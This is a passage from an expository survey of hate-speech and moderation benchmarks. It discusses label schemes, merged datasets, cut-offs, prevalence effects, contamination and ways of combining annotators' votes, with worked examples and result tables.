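Researchers disagree in the same way about which of Davidson's tweets to count as positive. A prompt in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) tells the model that offensive language is not hate speech, which leaves about 5% of the tweets positive. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, count both hate speech and offensive language as unsafe, and 83% of the texts in their version are positive.

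### Keeping three classes

A benchmark can keep "offensive" as a separate class instead of merging it with another, but every model that Paschalides and colleagues tested did worse with three classes than with two. Sol scored best among the models without task-specific training, but two simple classifiers trained on 5,000 of HateXplain's own labelled posts did better. These were DistilBERT and a logistic regression on words and character sequences.

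| Model | F1, hateful | F1, offensive | F1, normal | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained on HateXplain | .737 | .473 | .706 | .639 |
| DistilBERT, trained on HateXplain | .722 | .448 | .717 | .629 |
| GPT-6 Sol | .694 | .448 | .671 | .604 |
| Laya, the best decision model | .703 | .316 | .692 | .570 |

Sol may have done worse because it lacked information about where HateXplain's annotators drew the line between hateful and offensive. This fits the other results better than a weaker ability to recognize hate speech. DistilBERT trained on HateXplain scored .334 on HateCheck's yes-or-no test, where Sol scored .976, so DistilBERT had not learned to recognize hate speech better in general. Sol also worked from Davidson's definition rather than HateXplain's own instructions, and that definition leaves annotators to decide when an insult demeans a whole group.

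However, training on the labels helps only to a limited extent. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained on HateXplain's full training set. Four versions of BERT, an older and fairly small language model, had three-class macro-F1 scores between .67 and .70. Older kinds of neural network scored between .58 and .63, so some were no better than Sol despite being trained on thousands of labels. The labels themselves are probably part of the difficulty, since annotators often disagreed about what was hateful and what was merely offensive.

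The gap between Sol and the two classifiers is also small for a sample of 1,000 posts, where an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. A more direct test would give Sol some labelled HateXplain posts as examples. If its score then rose to match the classifiers', unfamiliarity with the boundary would probably explain the gap.

### Merging datasets that have different classes

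The problem grows when researchers combine datasets. Machlovi and colleagues merged ten datasets into one with two classes, "safe" and "unsafe", and used it to fine-tune Phi-4, a Microsoft language model. The resulting model, SafePhi, had a macro-F1 of .89 on held-out test data from the merged set, compared with .77 for OpenAI's moderation service and .74 for Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier.

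To merge the collections, Machlovi and colleagues converted each one's classes to safe or unsafe. Hateful and offensive posts, sexist tweets, and tweets about "force" in a dataset on political protests all became unsafe. As a result, a tweet reporting that police had fired tear gas counted as unsafe. Every comment from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled by emotion, became safe. The unsafe class also includes slurs used without contempt and harmless words spelled like slurs, although HateCheck labels such uses as non-hateful.

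| Source | Texts in the training data | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | 48,823 | 0% |
| Slur corpus | 36,050 | 98% |
| Social Bias Frames | 36,017 | 49% |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 35,649 | 26% |
| Davidson | 35,014 | 83% |
| HateXplain | 18,167 | 70% |
| Four smaller sources | 27,018 | 14% |

At least one conversion of a dataset's labels into new classes is hard to reconstruct. Machlovi and colleagues count 12,757 HateXplain posts as unsafe, but only 11,415 posts in the whole dataset have a majority label of hateful or offensive. They do not explain where the rest came from.

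The sources differ so much that a program could label most texts correctly just by recognising where they came from. If it always gave each source's more common label, it would be 82% accurate on the training data and have a macro-F1 of .81, higher than both outside moderators scored on the test data. Unlike the outside moderators, SafePhi could have learned some of these patterns.

SafePhi's results on other data support this suspicion. On a set of tweets labelled for hate, its macro-F1 was .53, against .66 for Llama Guard and .65 for OpenAI's service. It scored .52 on each of two sets labelled for offensive language, while OpenAI's service scored .73. SafePhi did slightly better than both on HateCheck, with .85 against .84 and .80. Its 12-point lead on the merged data therefore mostly shows that it learned the merged labels, and is poor evidence that it would moderate a platform better.

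### Several labels at once

All the schemes so far give each text one label, but one post can break several rules. A comment that uses a national stereotype to insult a politician may break both a rule on insults and a rule on nationality. A model that detects only the insult still counts as fully correct on a yes-or-no benchmark.

Dong and colleagues test this in a separate part of their GMP benchmark. It has 1,400 texts and 12 kinds of violation, and a model must list every violation it finds. Of the 980 texts that break a rule, 81% break more than one. The main new measure is coverage, calculated only on those 980 texts:

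coverage = average of (correct labels the model found ÷ all correct labels for the text)

A model that finds only the insult in the example above has a coverage of 1 ÷ 2 = .50 on that comment. Coverage does not penalise wrong labels, so a model that listed all 12 violations every time would have perfect coverage. Dong and colleagues therefore also report how many harmless texts a model does not flag, along with macro-F1 and micro-F1. Micro-F1 pools the labels for all kinds of violation before calculating the score, so common violations count for more.

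| Model | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Coverage | Harmless texts left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .83 | .58 | .81 | 95% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | .83 | .57 | .86 | 97% |
| GPT-4o mini | .77 | .54 | .78 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .77 | .52 | .75 | 95% |

The gap between micro-F1 and macro-F1 comes from rare violations. The five rarest kinds, which include drug abuse and attacks on disabled people, make up 11% of the labels but 42% of the weight in macro-F1. A platform that looked only at micro-F1 could choose a model that handles insults well but misses attacks on disabled people.

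The results are weaker evidence of how often models miss violations in ordinary posts. Dong and colleagues had Grok-3, a language model from xAI, combine short fragments into texts that break several rules, so the 81% reflects a design choice. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-v3.1 were also two of the three models that produced most of the reference labels, which probably raised those two models' scores.

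### A graded scale

A list of violations does not distinguish a mild insult from a death threat. Kennedy and colleagues tried to capture that difference in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Their eight levels run from supportive messages and counter-speech through neutral mentions, bias, hostility and dehumanisation to violence and genocide.

Annotators did not choose a level directly. They answered ten survey items about each comment, including how disrespectful, insulting, dehumanising or violent it was, and each item had a set of ordered answers. Kennedy and colleagues combined these answers with a faceted Rasch model, a method for separating the qualities of the thing rated from the habits of the people rating it. For any two neighbouring answers to an item, the model is:

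log(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that annotator j gives answer k to item i about comment n, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next lower answer. The other terms are:

- θₙ is the comment's hate speech score, which the corpus reports.
- δᵢ is the item's difficulty. Few comments support genocide, so a high answer to that item is a sign of a much higher score than a high answer about disrespect.
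- αⱼ is the annotator's severity. In this formula, a higher value means that the annotator is slower to choose a more hateful answer.
- τₖ is the extra difficulty of moving from answer k − 1 to answer k.

Suppose a comment has a score of 1, the item's difficulty is .5 and the step's difficulty is 0. For an annotator with a severity of 0, the right-hand side is .5, so the odds of the higher of the two answers are e^.5, or about 1.65 to 1, which is a probability of 62%. For annotators with severities of 1 and −1, the probabilities are 38% and 82%. Under the model, these last two annotators will often answer differently, so a majority vote would depend on which of them saw the comment.

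In practice, software takes all the answers and finds the values of the four terms that best fit them. This works only if annotators rate some of the same comments, because otherwise a lenient annotator would look the same as one who received milder comments. Each annotator therefore rated six comments from a shared reference set and 20 more that other annotators also rated.

Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94% for the scores, enough to tell apart five or six levels but not all eight. A single score also makes sense only if the ten items measure one underlying quality. Answers on violence and genocide correlate at .93, but some pairs of items correlate at only .31, so two comments with the same score can be objectionable for different reasons.

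Researchers can score a model against such a scale by correlation or average error. Kennedy and colleagues' best model had a correlation of .84 with the annotators' scores, compared with .66 for Jigsaw's toxicity model. But a moderator who wants to remove comments still needs a cut-off. Machlovi and colleagues used .5, which classified 26% of the comments as unsafe. Paschalides and colleagues instead used majority labels, which classified 24% of their test set as hateful. The percentages are close, but the two methods would not necessarily select the same comments.

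### Moving the cut-off

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, tested how much the cut-off matters for guard models, which check a chatbot's prompts and responses. Their benchmark sorts texts into five tiers, from benign to extreme, and has three versions of the reference labels. The strict version labels only benign texts as safe, the moderate version also includes the low tier, and the loose version includes the moderate tier as well.

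The table gives F1 for the unsafe class on user prompts. For each version, Ding and colleagues chose a threshold for Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team, and another for FlexGuard, their own model, which returns a risk score from 0 to 100. They gave GPT-5 written rules instead.

| Version | Unsafe texts | Flagging everything | Qwen3Guard | GPT-5 | FlexGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
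| Strict | 50% | .67 | .83 | .71 | .84 |
| Moderate | 37.5% | .55 | .75 | .78 | .83 |
| Loose | 25% | .40 | .67 | .71 | .78 |

Qwen3Guard's F1 fell from .83 on the strict labels to .67 on the looser ones. This does not by itself show that its judgments got worse, though Ding and colleagues interpret it as a failure to adapt. F1 tends to fall when unsafe texts are rarer, as they are under GMP's more permissive rules, and Qwen3Guard's lead over a program that flags everything grew from .16 to .27. An older version of Llama Guard also scored .67, but on the strict labels, where flagging everything does just as well.

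Comparing models at the same cut-off is more informative. GPT-5 was 12 points behind Qwen3Guard on the strict labels and 4 points ahead on the loose ones. FlexGuard was ahead of both throughout, but it had an advantage because Ding and colleagues trained it on scores from a rubric with the same five tiers.

### A middle class in guard models

Qwen3Guard also has a simpler way to adjust to a platform's rules: a third class, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines it as content whose harmfulness depends on context or is open to disagreement across applications. A platform can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

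Qwen3Guard's "controversial" class could include posts about almost anything, whereas HateXplain's "offensive" class covers a particular kind of post. Qwen3Guard's categories don't separate hate speech from other insults either, because "unethical acts" covers both, along with defamation and some misinformation. A platform that wants to remove hate speech but allow other insults therefore can't do so just by changing Qwen3Guard's mode.

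The Qwen team used models rather than people to decide which training texts were controversial. It split its training data in half and trained models on each half with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that some models flagged more texts than others. The models then labelled the half they had not been trained on. The team classed a text as controversial when the stricter and more permissive models disagreed about it. The label therefore marks texts near the models' own decision boundary, which may not be the texts on which platforms' policies differ.

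The benchmark results suggest that they often are. The table gives F1 scores on English prompts for the largest version of Qwen3Guard, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Controversial counted as unsafe | Controversial counted as safe |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | .689 | .828 |
| OpenAI Moderation | .688 | .813 |
| Aegis | .914 | .760 |
| Aegis 2.0 | .861 | .825 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | .995 | .974 |
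| HarmBench | 1.000 | .985 |
| WildGuardTest | .889 | .856 |
| Average | .862 | .863 |

Changing how the middle class is treated moves the score by 14 points on ToxicChat and by 15 points in the opposite direction on Aegis. The Qwen team attributes this to the benchmarks' policies, since ToxicChat's and OpenAI's labels are more permissive. A 4-billion-parameter version that the team trained without the middle class scored .711 on ToxicChat and .861 on Aegis. With the middle class and the better mode for each benchmark, the scores were .809 and .909.

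The Qwen team reports a headline average of .900, but it chose the better mode for each benchmark after seeing the results. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about .86, slightly below the .870 of PolyGuard, a competing model that offers no such choice. The higher figure is a fair guide for a platform that has labelled enough of its own texts to know which mode suits its policy. Other platforms would have to guess, and Ding and colleagues' tests suggest that the guess matters mainly for prompts. On their five prompt benchmarks, loose mode averaged .840 and strict mode .797, but on six sets of chatbot responses the averages were .876 for loose mode and .874 for strict.

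## Choosing the texts and the share that is hateful

A benchmark's makers can search a platform for posts with certain words, sample posts at random, write texts that classifiers get wrong, or fill in templates. Their choice affects how difficult the texts are and what share of them is hateful, and both affect a model's score.

| Source | Example, with share hateful | What it makes easy | What it makes hard |
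|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Davidson (5%), HateXplain (31%) | Finding explicit abuse cheaply | Testing hate without the listed words, or false alarms on everyday posts |
| Random sample | HateDay (0.7%) | Estimating how a model would do on that platform | Collecting enough hateful posts |
| Texts written to fool classifiers | Dynamically Generated (54%) | Finding weaknesses | Knowing how often those weaknesses matter |
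| Templates | HateCheck (69%) | Tracing an error to one feature of a sentence | Representing long, ambiguous or conversational posts |

The share of keyword search results that are hateful depends on how researchers narrow the search. *Hate Lingo* (2018) and Davidson's dataset both used terms from Hatebase, but annotators labeled only 5% of Davidson's tweets as hate speech. *Hate Lingo* reports 95.6% for a sample of its tweets about groups and 97.8% for a sample of those aimed at individuals. It kept a tweet in the collection aimed at individuals only if the tweet mentioned another account and contained a word such as "you". Different definitions and annotators may explain part of the difference. Keyword searches also miss hate speech that doesn't use the listed terms, and the non-hateful tweets they collect contain words that are rare in everyday posts.

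Random sampling avoids both problems, but it requires many annotations to find a few hateful texts. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sampled 240,000 tweets from all those posted on September 21, 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four countries. Three annotators labeled each tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful. The Kenyan sample took 60,000 judgments and contained 31 hateful tweets. If a model caught half of those 31, the 95% margin of error on its recall would be about 18 percentage points.

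Texts written to fool a classifier are designed to be hard only for the classifier the writers were working against, which for the Dynamically Generated dataset dates from 2020. Many texts in this dataset are edited copies of others, so Paschalides and colleagues removed 14.7% of the training texts to avoid testing their classifiers on near-copies. Their DistilBERT classifier reached a macro-F1 of .845 on HateCheck after training on this dataset, but only .273 after training on the social media comments in Measuring Hate Speech. Training on texts written to test classifiers evidently helps with other texts of that kind.

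Language models can write test texts too. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) describes a set of 5,054 hateful and 5,899 non-hateful texts produced this way. None of the OpenAI models added for the study wrote any hate speech, while Mistral wrote the most. The hateful texts in such a set therefore reflect the style of the models that still generate hate speech.

### How HateCheck is built

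HateCheck began with a list of 59 abilities a detector might need. Röttger and colleagues compiled it from earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees complained, for example, that moderation systems flag people who quote hate speech to criticise it.

The researchers kept 29 abilities, 18 about hateful texts and 11 about non-hateful ones. They dropped any that required images, other languages or the surrounding conversation, and any where people disagreed about the right answer, such as judging hateful jokes.

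Each non-hateful case is a slightly altered version of a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants" for "I hate immigrants". A model that reacts only to the name of a group will get one of the two wrong. The researchers generated 3,495 of the original 3,901 cases from templates and wrote the other 406 individually. Five annotators then checked every case. For 22 cases, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed these and everything else made from the same templates, 173 cases in total, which left 3,728.

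*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) applies the same design to ten more languages. It omits reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

The test was very informative when detectors did badly on it. In December 2020, Perspective caught almost all the plainly worded hate, but it correctly labeled as non-hateful only 3.8% of sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die" and 15.6% of those that quote hate speech to denounce it. A platform learns much less from GPT-6 Sol's macro-F1 of .976. As Röttger and colleagues warn, success on a functional test shows only that a model lacks the particular weakness being tested.

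HateCheck is easier to classify than ordinary traffic because its cases average nine words, usually express one idea and have a label that nearly everyone accepts. Real posts can be replies that make no sense alone, or can mix insult, irony and politics. HateCheck's 3,728 cases are also not all independent, since 2,947 of them come from 421 templates, each filled in with seven groups.

### Changing only the group

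Those repeated templates let researchers test whether a model's verdict changes when only the named group does, which is hardly possible with real posts. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) used the 421 templates to run this test on four models from Chinese companies. All four did well on HateCheck as a whole, with balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful cases) between .953 and .966.

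| Model | Balanced accuracy, all of HateCheck | Hateful templates where the verdict depended on the group | Extra misses for women (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | .959 | 10.5% | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek Flash | .966 | 6.2% | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | .965 | 2.2% | 1.6 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | .953 | 0.9% | Not clearly different from zero |

The last column is the share of hateful statements about women that the model missed, minus the average share it missed when the same statements named the other six groups. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. The model with the highest balanced accuracy had the second-largest gap, and the model with the lowest had the fewest reversals, so a platform choosing by the overall score would not see these differences.

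Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not reliably narrow the gap for women. Hy4's gap fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but both drops could be due to chance. With the definition, Hy4 also missed more attacks on immigrants, and its stated reason was that the definition did not list them. This reading is defensible because the definition mentions national origin but not immigration status.

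GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful cases about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of the 13 errors in cases about Black people were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On identical templates the difference shrank to 3.6 points, so part of the apparent bias came from the choice of test cases.

### When hateful posts are rare

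HateCheck and HateXplain both contain a far higher share of hateful texts than most platforms do. This matters because precision depends on prevalence as well as on the model:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

The false-alarm rate is the share of non-hateful posts that the model flags. Sol flagged about 261 of HateXplain's 1,330 non-hateful posts, a rate of 19.6%. The table applies that rate and Sol's recall of .78 to 100,000 posts.

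| Share hateful | Hateful posts caught | Non-hateful posts flagged | Precision | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% (HateXplain) | 24,100 | 13,600 | .64 | .77 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 17,700 | .31 | .66 |
| 1% | 780 | 19,400 | .04 | .48 |
| 0.4% (English tweets in HateDay) | 310 | 19,500 | .02 | .46 |

If only 1% of posts were hateful, about 24 of every 25 flags would be wrong, even though the model classifies hateful and non-hateful posts as well as before. Its accuracy would stay at 80%, so a platform that tracked only accuracy would not notice the change.

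The calculation assumes that Sol's recall and false-alarm rate would be the same on live traffic, but the false-alarm rate would probably be lower. Of HateXplain's non-hateful posts, 41% are offensive. If Sol flagged 42% of those, as in its three-class test, it flagged only about 4% of the normal ones. At those rates, if 5,000 of the 100,000 live posts were offensive and 94,000 were normal, Sol would wrongly flag about 5,800 posts instead of 19,400, and its precision would be about 12%. Precision could be even higher, because everyday posts contain fewer suspicious words than HateXplain's "normal" ones. But recall could be lower than .78 if live hate speech uses fewer slurs.

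### A balanced test set from an unbalanced forum

Some benchmark makers choose what share of the texts is toxic. In *ToxiFrench*, Delaval, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 53,622 comments from a French video game forum, using bans and deletions to decide which to annotate first. By their count, less than 5% of the comments were toxic. They set aside 1,388 comments for testing, with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic ones so that the results would be easier to interpret.

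A balanced set makes good use of annotators' time because it measures performance on toxic and non-toxic comments with equal precision. But it can reverse the ranking two models would have on a forum where toxic comments are rarer. The lower rows of this table recalculate the published results for a forum where 4% of comments are toxic, the share in ToxiFrench's training data.

| | GPT-4o | Llama Guard |
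|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments flagged | 99% | 38% |
| Non-toxic comments left alone | 70% | 97% |
| Accuracy, 50% toxic | 84% | 68% |
| Precision, 50% toxic | .77 | .93 |
| Accuracy, 4% toxic | 71% | 95% |
| Precision, 4% toxic | .12 | .35 |

GPT-4o is 16 points more accurate than Llama Guard on the balanced set but 24 points less accurate at the lower prevalence. Even so, Llama Guard may not be the better choice for the forum, because it misses most toxic comments. Reporting recall and the false-alarm rate separately avoids this dependence on the test set's prevalence, because a platform can combine the two rates with its own prevalence.

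Here too, the false-alarm rates are probably higher than they would be on the whole forum. Judging from its results, GPT-4o mini flagged about 23% of the non-toxic comments in the balanced set. When Delaval and colleagues used the same model to sort the full collection, with a longer prompt and a cut-off on its toxicity score, about 90% of the comments passed as non-toxic. At most about 6% of the non-toxic comments can have been flagged there. The prompts differ, but the non-toxic comments in the balanced set also seem to be harder to classify, on average, than those in the full collection.

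Overflagging is also common in other tests. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found that models often called 60–70% of sentences harmful when only 10–40% were.

### A day of Twitter

HateDay replaces these projections with a measurement. Tonneau and colleagues tested publicly available classifiers, Perspective, and two language models with 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 and Aya 23) on HateDay, on existing research datasets and on HateCheck in six languages. Their metric was average precision, which summarises a model's precision across all possible thresholds. It averaged 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the research datasets and 9.4% on HateDay.

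Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the usual benchmarks greatly overestimate performance on real posts. That is true of the performance a platform would see, but the three figures exaggerate how much worse the models' judgments became. A model that scores texts at random has an average precision roughly equal to the share of texts that are hateful, which is about 69% on the English HateCheck and 0.7% on HateDay. The 9.4% on HateDay is therefore about 13 times the chance level, while the 87.2% on HateCheck is about 1.3 times the chance level.

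The models' errors are better evidence that ordinary tweets are hard to judge. Among the 50 tweets that the best model for each language or country rated most hateful, an average of 32% were offensive but not hateful. Offensive tweets outnumber hateful ones by between 2.5 and 19 to 1, depending on the sample, so a model that mistakes even a small share of offensive tweets for hateful ones produces many false positives. Other high-scoring tweets reported someone else's hateful remarks or were replies that nobody could judge without seeing the conversation.

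The hateful tweets that models missed were disproportionately about politics or gender. Political hate makes up 66% of the hate speech in HateDay's German sample, where "Greens are vermin" counts as hateful. HateCheck, by contrast, labels "Death to all capitalists" non-hateful because capitalists are not a protected group. The low scores on HateDay therefore partly reflect a different definition of hate speech. Models also did better where existing datasets covered the kinds of hate that were common locally (a correlation of .76 across the 12 samples), but the number of labelled texts did not correlate significantly with performance.

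Tonneau and colleagues also calculated how much human review the best models would require. Catching more than 80% of hateful tweets would mean reviewing at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English. Reviewing 1% of all tweets would catch only 20–40% of the hateful ones in most samples. These figures come from one platform on one day and from models available in 2024. The study did not test the largest commercial language models, so current models could require much less review.

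Two studies from 2026 tested other language models on platform posts, though on a smaller scale. In *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents*, GPT-4o was 97.7% accurate on 133 posts from Bluesky, a social network. Only three of the posts were hateful, so a program that flagged nothing would have been just as accurate. GPT-4o caught one of the three, but three posts are far too few to estimate recall.

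*ToxiTwitch* (2026) tested a Llama and a DeepSeek model on chat from two channels of the streaming site Twitch. Recall was high, at .81 to .90, but precision was only .25 to .37. The published scores imply that about 8% of messages were toxic in one channel and 23% in the other, and that the models wrongly flagged roughly 16–23% of the non-toxic messages in the first channel and 45–58% in the second. Precision was still higher in the second channel because toxic messages were more common there. A false-alarm rate measured in one community may therefore not hold in another, even on the same platform.

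### Test texts in the training data

A model may also do well on a benchmark because it was exposed to the answers. HateCheck's cases and labels have been publicly available on GitHub since its release, and HateXplain, Measuring Hate Speech and HateDay are public too. *WinoWhat* (2025) describes contamination as exposure to benchmark data during training that inflates the results. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that contamination can happen during initial training, later fine-tuning or after a model's release.

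Training on a benchmark text is less serious than training on the text with its label, since a model may learn a tweet's wording without learning how three annotators labeled it. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) combined 36 English datasets to train a hate speech model. They consider it highly likely that language models have already been trained on the texts, because most come from public social media, but find it much harder to assess whether the labels were included.

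Related data can raise scores even if the test set itself stays out of training. Edman and colleagues' base model had a macro-F1 of .468 on HateXplain's three classes before any hate speech training. Training on the other datasets raised this to .601, and adding HateXplain's own training posts raised it to .695. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) found that on summarising and question-answering tasks, training GPT-2 Large, a much older model, on similar material often helped as much as training it on the test data. Learning from related examples is a legitimate way to improve, but it makes comparisons between "untrained" models uncertain when nobody outside the companies knows what data the models were trained on.

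The usual checks work poorly here. Searching the training data for long runs of words from the test set requires access to that data and can miss paraphrases. According to *WinoWhat*, the developers of GPT-3 looked for runs of 13 words. Most HateCheck cases are shorter than that. Another check, Min-K% Prob, looks at the words in a text that a model finds least predictable, on the theory that these are less unexpected if the text was in the training data. *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) used it on four datasets about social bias and found nothing suspicious, but acknowledges that no such method can guarantee a clean test. Formulaic sentences like HateCheck's are especially hard to check this way because their words are predictable even to a model that has never seen them.

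Sol scored only .682 on Measuring Hate Speech, so it had evidently not memorised most of those labels. Hy4 missed 30 of HateCheck's 325 hateful templates when they named women, which would be odd if it had memorised the answers. These results don't rule out a smaller boost from memorisation, which could account for part of Sol's .976 on HateCheck.

New texts are a better safeguard than any of these checks. A platform can write new sentences for each of HateCheck's functional tests and see whether a model's score drops. It can also label a random sample of posts made after the model's training ended, which would also measure the share of the platform's posts that are hateful and the model's false-alarm rate.

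## Choosing who labels and how their votes are combined

An aggregation rule, commonly majority vote, turns several annotators' answers into one reference label. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, lists 48 whose creators resolved disagreements by majority vote.

| Aggregation rule | A comment counts as toxic if |
|---|---|
| Any vote | At least one annotator flags it |
| Majority | More than half of the annotators flag it |
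| Unanimity | Every annotator flags it |
| Threshold on the mean | The annotators' average rating is above a chosen value |
| Reliability weighting | "Toxic" wins after annotators who seem more accurate receive more weight |
| Target-group weighting | "Toxic" wins after annotators from the group that the comment is about receive more weight |

Averaging annotators' ratings takes account of how strongly they feel. Suppose three people rate a comment 2, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale, where anything above 3 is toxic. The mean is 3.3, so the comment counts as toxic, although only one of the three would have flagged it in a yes-or-no vote.

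An even number of annotators can also split equally between two labels. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) defines the majority label as one that at least half of the annotators chose, but in a tie both labels qualify. Dataset makers can ask another person to break the tie, or they can decide in advance which label to use.

### The same flags under different rules

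In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comments, each labeled by three annotators, a model is more likely to flag a comment when more of the annotators flagged it.

| Annotators who flag the comment | Comments | Model flags |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 30 (5%) |
| One | 180 | 72 (40%) |
| Two | 120 | 84 (70%) |
| Three | 100 | 95 (95%) |

The model flags 281 comments in all. The next table shows how those flags score under three aggregation rules, and on only the 700 comments whose annotators all agreed.

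| | Toxic comments | Correct flags | Precision | Recall | F1, toxic class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any vote | 400 | 251 | .89 | .63 | .74 | .82 |
| Majority | 220 | 179 | .64 | .81 | .71 | .86 |
| Unanimity | 100 | 95 | .34 | .95 | .50 | .81 |
| Unanimous comments only | 100 | 95 | .76 | .95 | .84 | .95 |

The model's output doesn't change, but when one vote is enough to label a comment toxic, the model seems to miss many toxic comments, and when the vote must be unanimous, two-thirds of its flags are false alarms. Dropping the 300 contested comments removes 108 of the 143 errors the model makes under majority vote, so its accuracy rises from .86 to .95.

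The rule can also change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose a more cautious model flags 1%, 10%, 40% and 90% of the comments in the four groups. Its F1 is .56 if any vote counts, .72 under majority and .69 under unanimity. It therefore scores 18 points below the first model when any vote counts and 19 points above it under unanimity.

Real datasets show similar shifts. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and had three native speakers of the relevant dialect label each one for sexism. The share of comments labelled sexist is 58% if one vote is enough, 42% under majority vote and 24% if all three must agree.

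In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) recruited 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and collected five ratings for each comment. They found that 47% of the comments were at least slightly toxic by the median rating, compared with about 85% by the highest rating, which counts a comment as toxic if any rater does. They used the median because a single unusual rating often determined the highest one. The gap would be smaller in a random sample, because they deliberately chose many comments that people were likely to disagree about.

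The best rule for combining votes depends on how the model will be used. If people review the flagged comments, it may be reasonable to label a comment toxic when even one annotator does, since reviewers can dismiss false alarms. If the model removes comments automatically, a platform might want the toxic label to require agreement from most or all annotators.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

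Under majority vote, a careless annotator counts for as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. Their application was patient records, but researchers now use the method for many kinds of labels. For toxic comments, it works as follows:

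1. Give each comment a provisional label, for example by majority vote.
2. Using those labels, estimate how often each annotator flags toxic comments and how often they flag harmless ones.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each comment is toxic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing.

Suppose 30% of comments are toxic. Annotator A flags 90% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones, while B and C each flag 60% of toxic comments and 40% of harmless ones. A flags a comment, but B and C do not. If the annotators make their errors independently, the two possibilities have these weights:

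toxic: .3 × .9 × .4 × .4 = .043

not toxic: .7 × .1 × .6 × .6 = .025

The probability that the comment is toxic is .043 ÷ (.043 + .025), or about 63%, so A outvotes the other two.

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes when Dawid and Skene's method improves on majority vote. If a few experts work among many people who answer at random, the random answers outweigh the experts' answers in a majority vote, while Dawid and Skene's method can identify the experts. But the method can do worse than majority vote when some annotators are experts on only one type of item, because it may give their labels too much weight on other types. For example, someone who reliably recognises antisemitism may be poor at recognising misogyny.

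A more basic problem for hate speech is that the method scores annotators by how well they agree with each other. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls this "a popularity contest for labels". If one annotator understands a coded insult that the other two regularly miss, the method tends to rate that annotator as unreliable and give their vote less weight than majority vote would. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) warns of a similar effect when developers weight annotators to improve a model's prediction of the majority label. People who often dissent then risk losing their influence altogether.

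Weighting votes by annotator reliability is easier to defend under prescriptive guidelines than under descriptive ones, where a low reliability score may only mean that the annotator holds a minority view.

Test questions with clear answers are a more direct way to find careless annotators. Bazaid and Zubiaga hid 450 test comments among the others, and every annotator labelled at least 95% of them correctly. Yet among the three Moroccan annotators, the share of all comments labelled sexist ranged from 33% to 55%. They evidently understood the task and paid attention, but disagreed about what counts as sexist.

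### How annotators' backgrounds affect the labels

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues estimated how each of several traits changed the odds that a person would rate a comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant.

| Trait | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
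| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 |
| Has seen others targeted | Has not | 0.78 |

The factor of 1.64 applies to the odds of flagging a comment, not the probability. If people who aren't LGBTQ+ flagged 20% of comments (odds of 1 to 4), otherwise similar LGBTQ+ people would flag about 29%. Men and women did not differ significantly.

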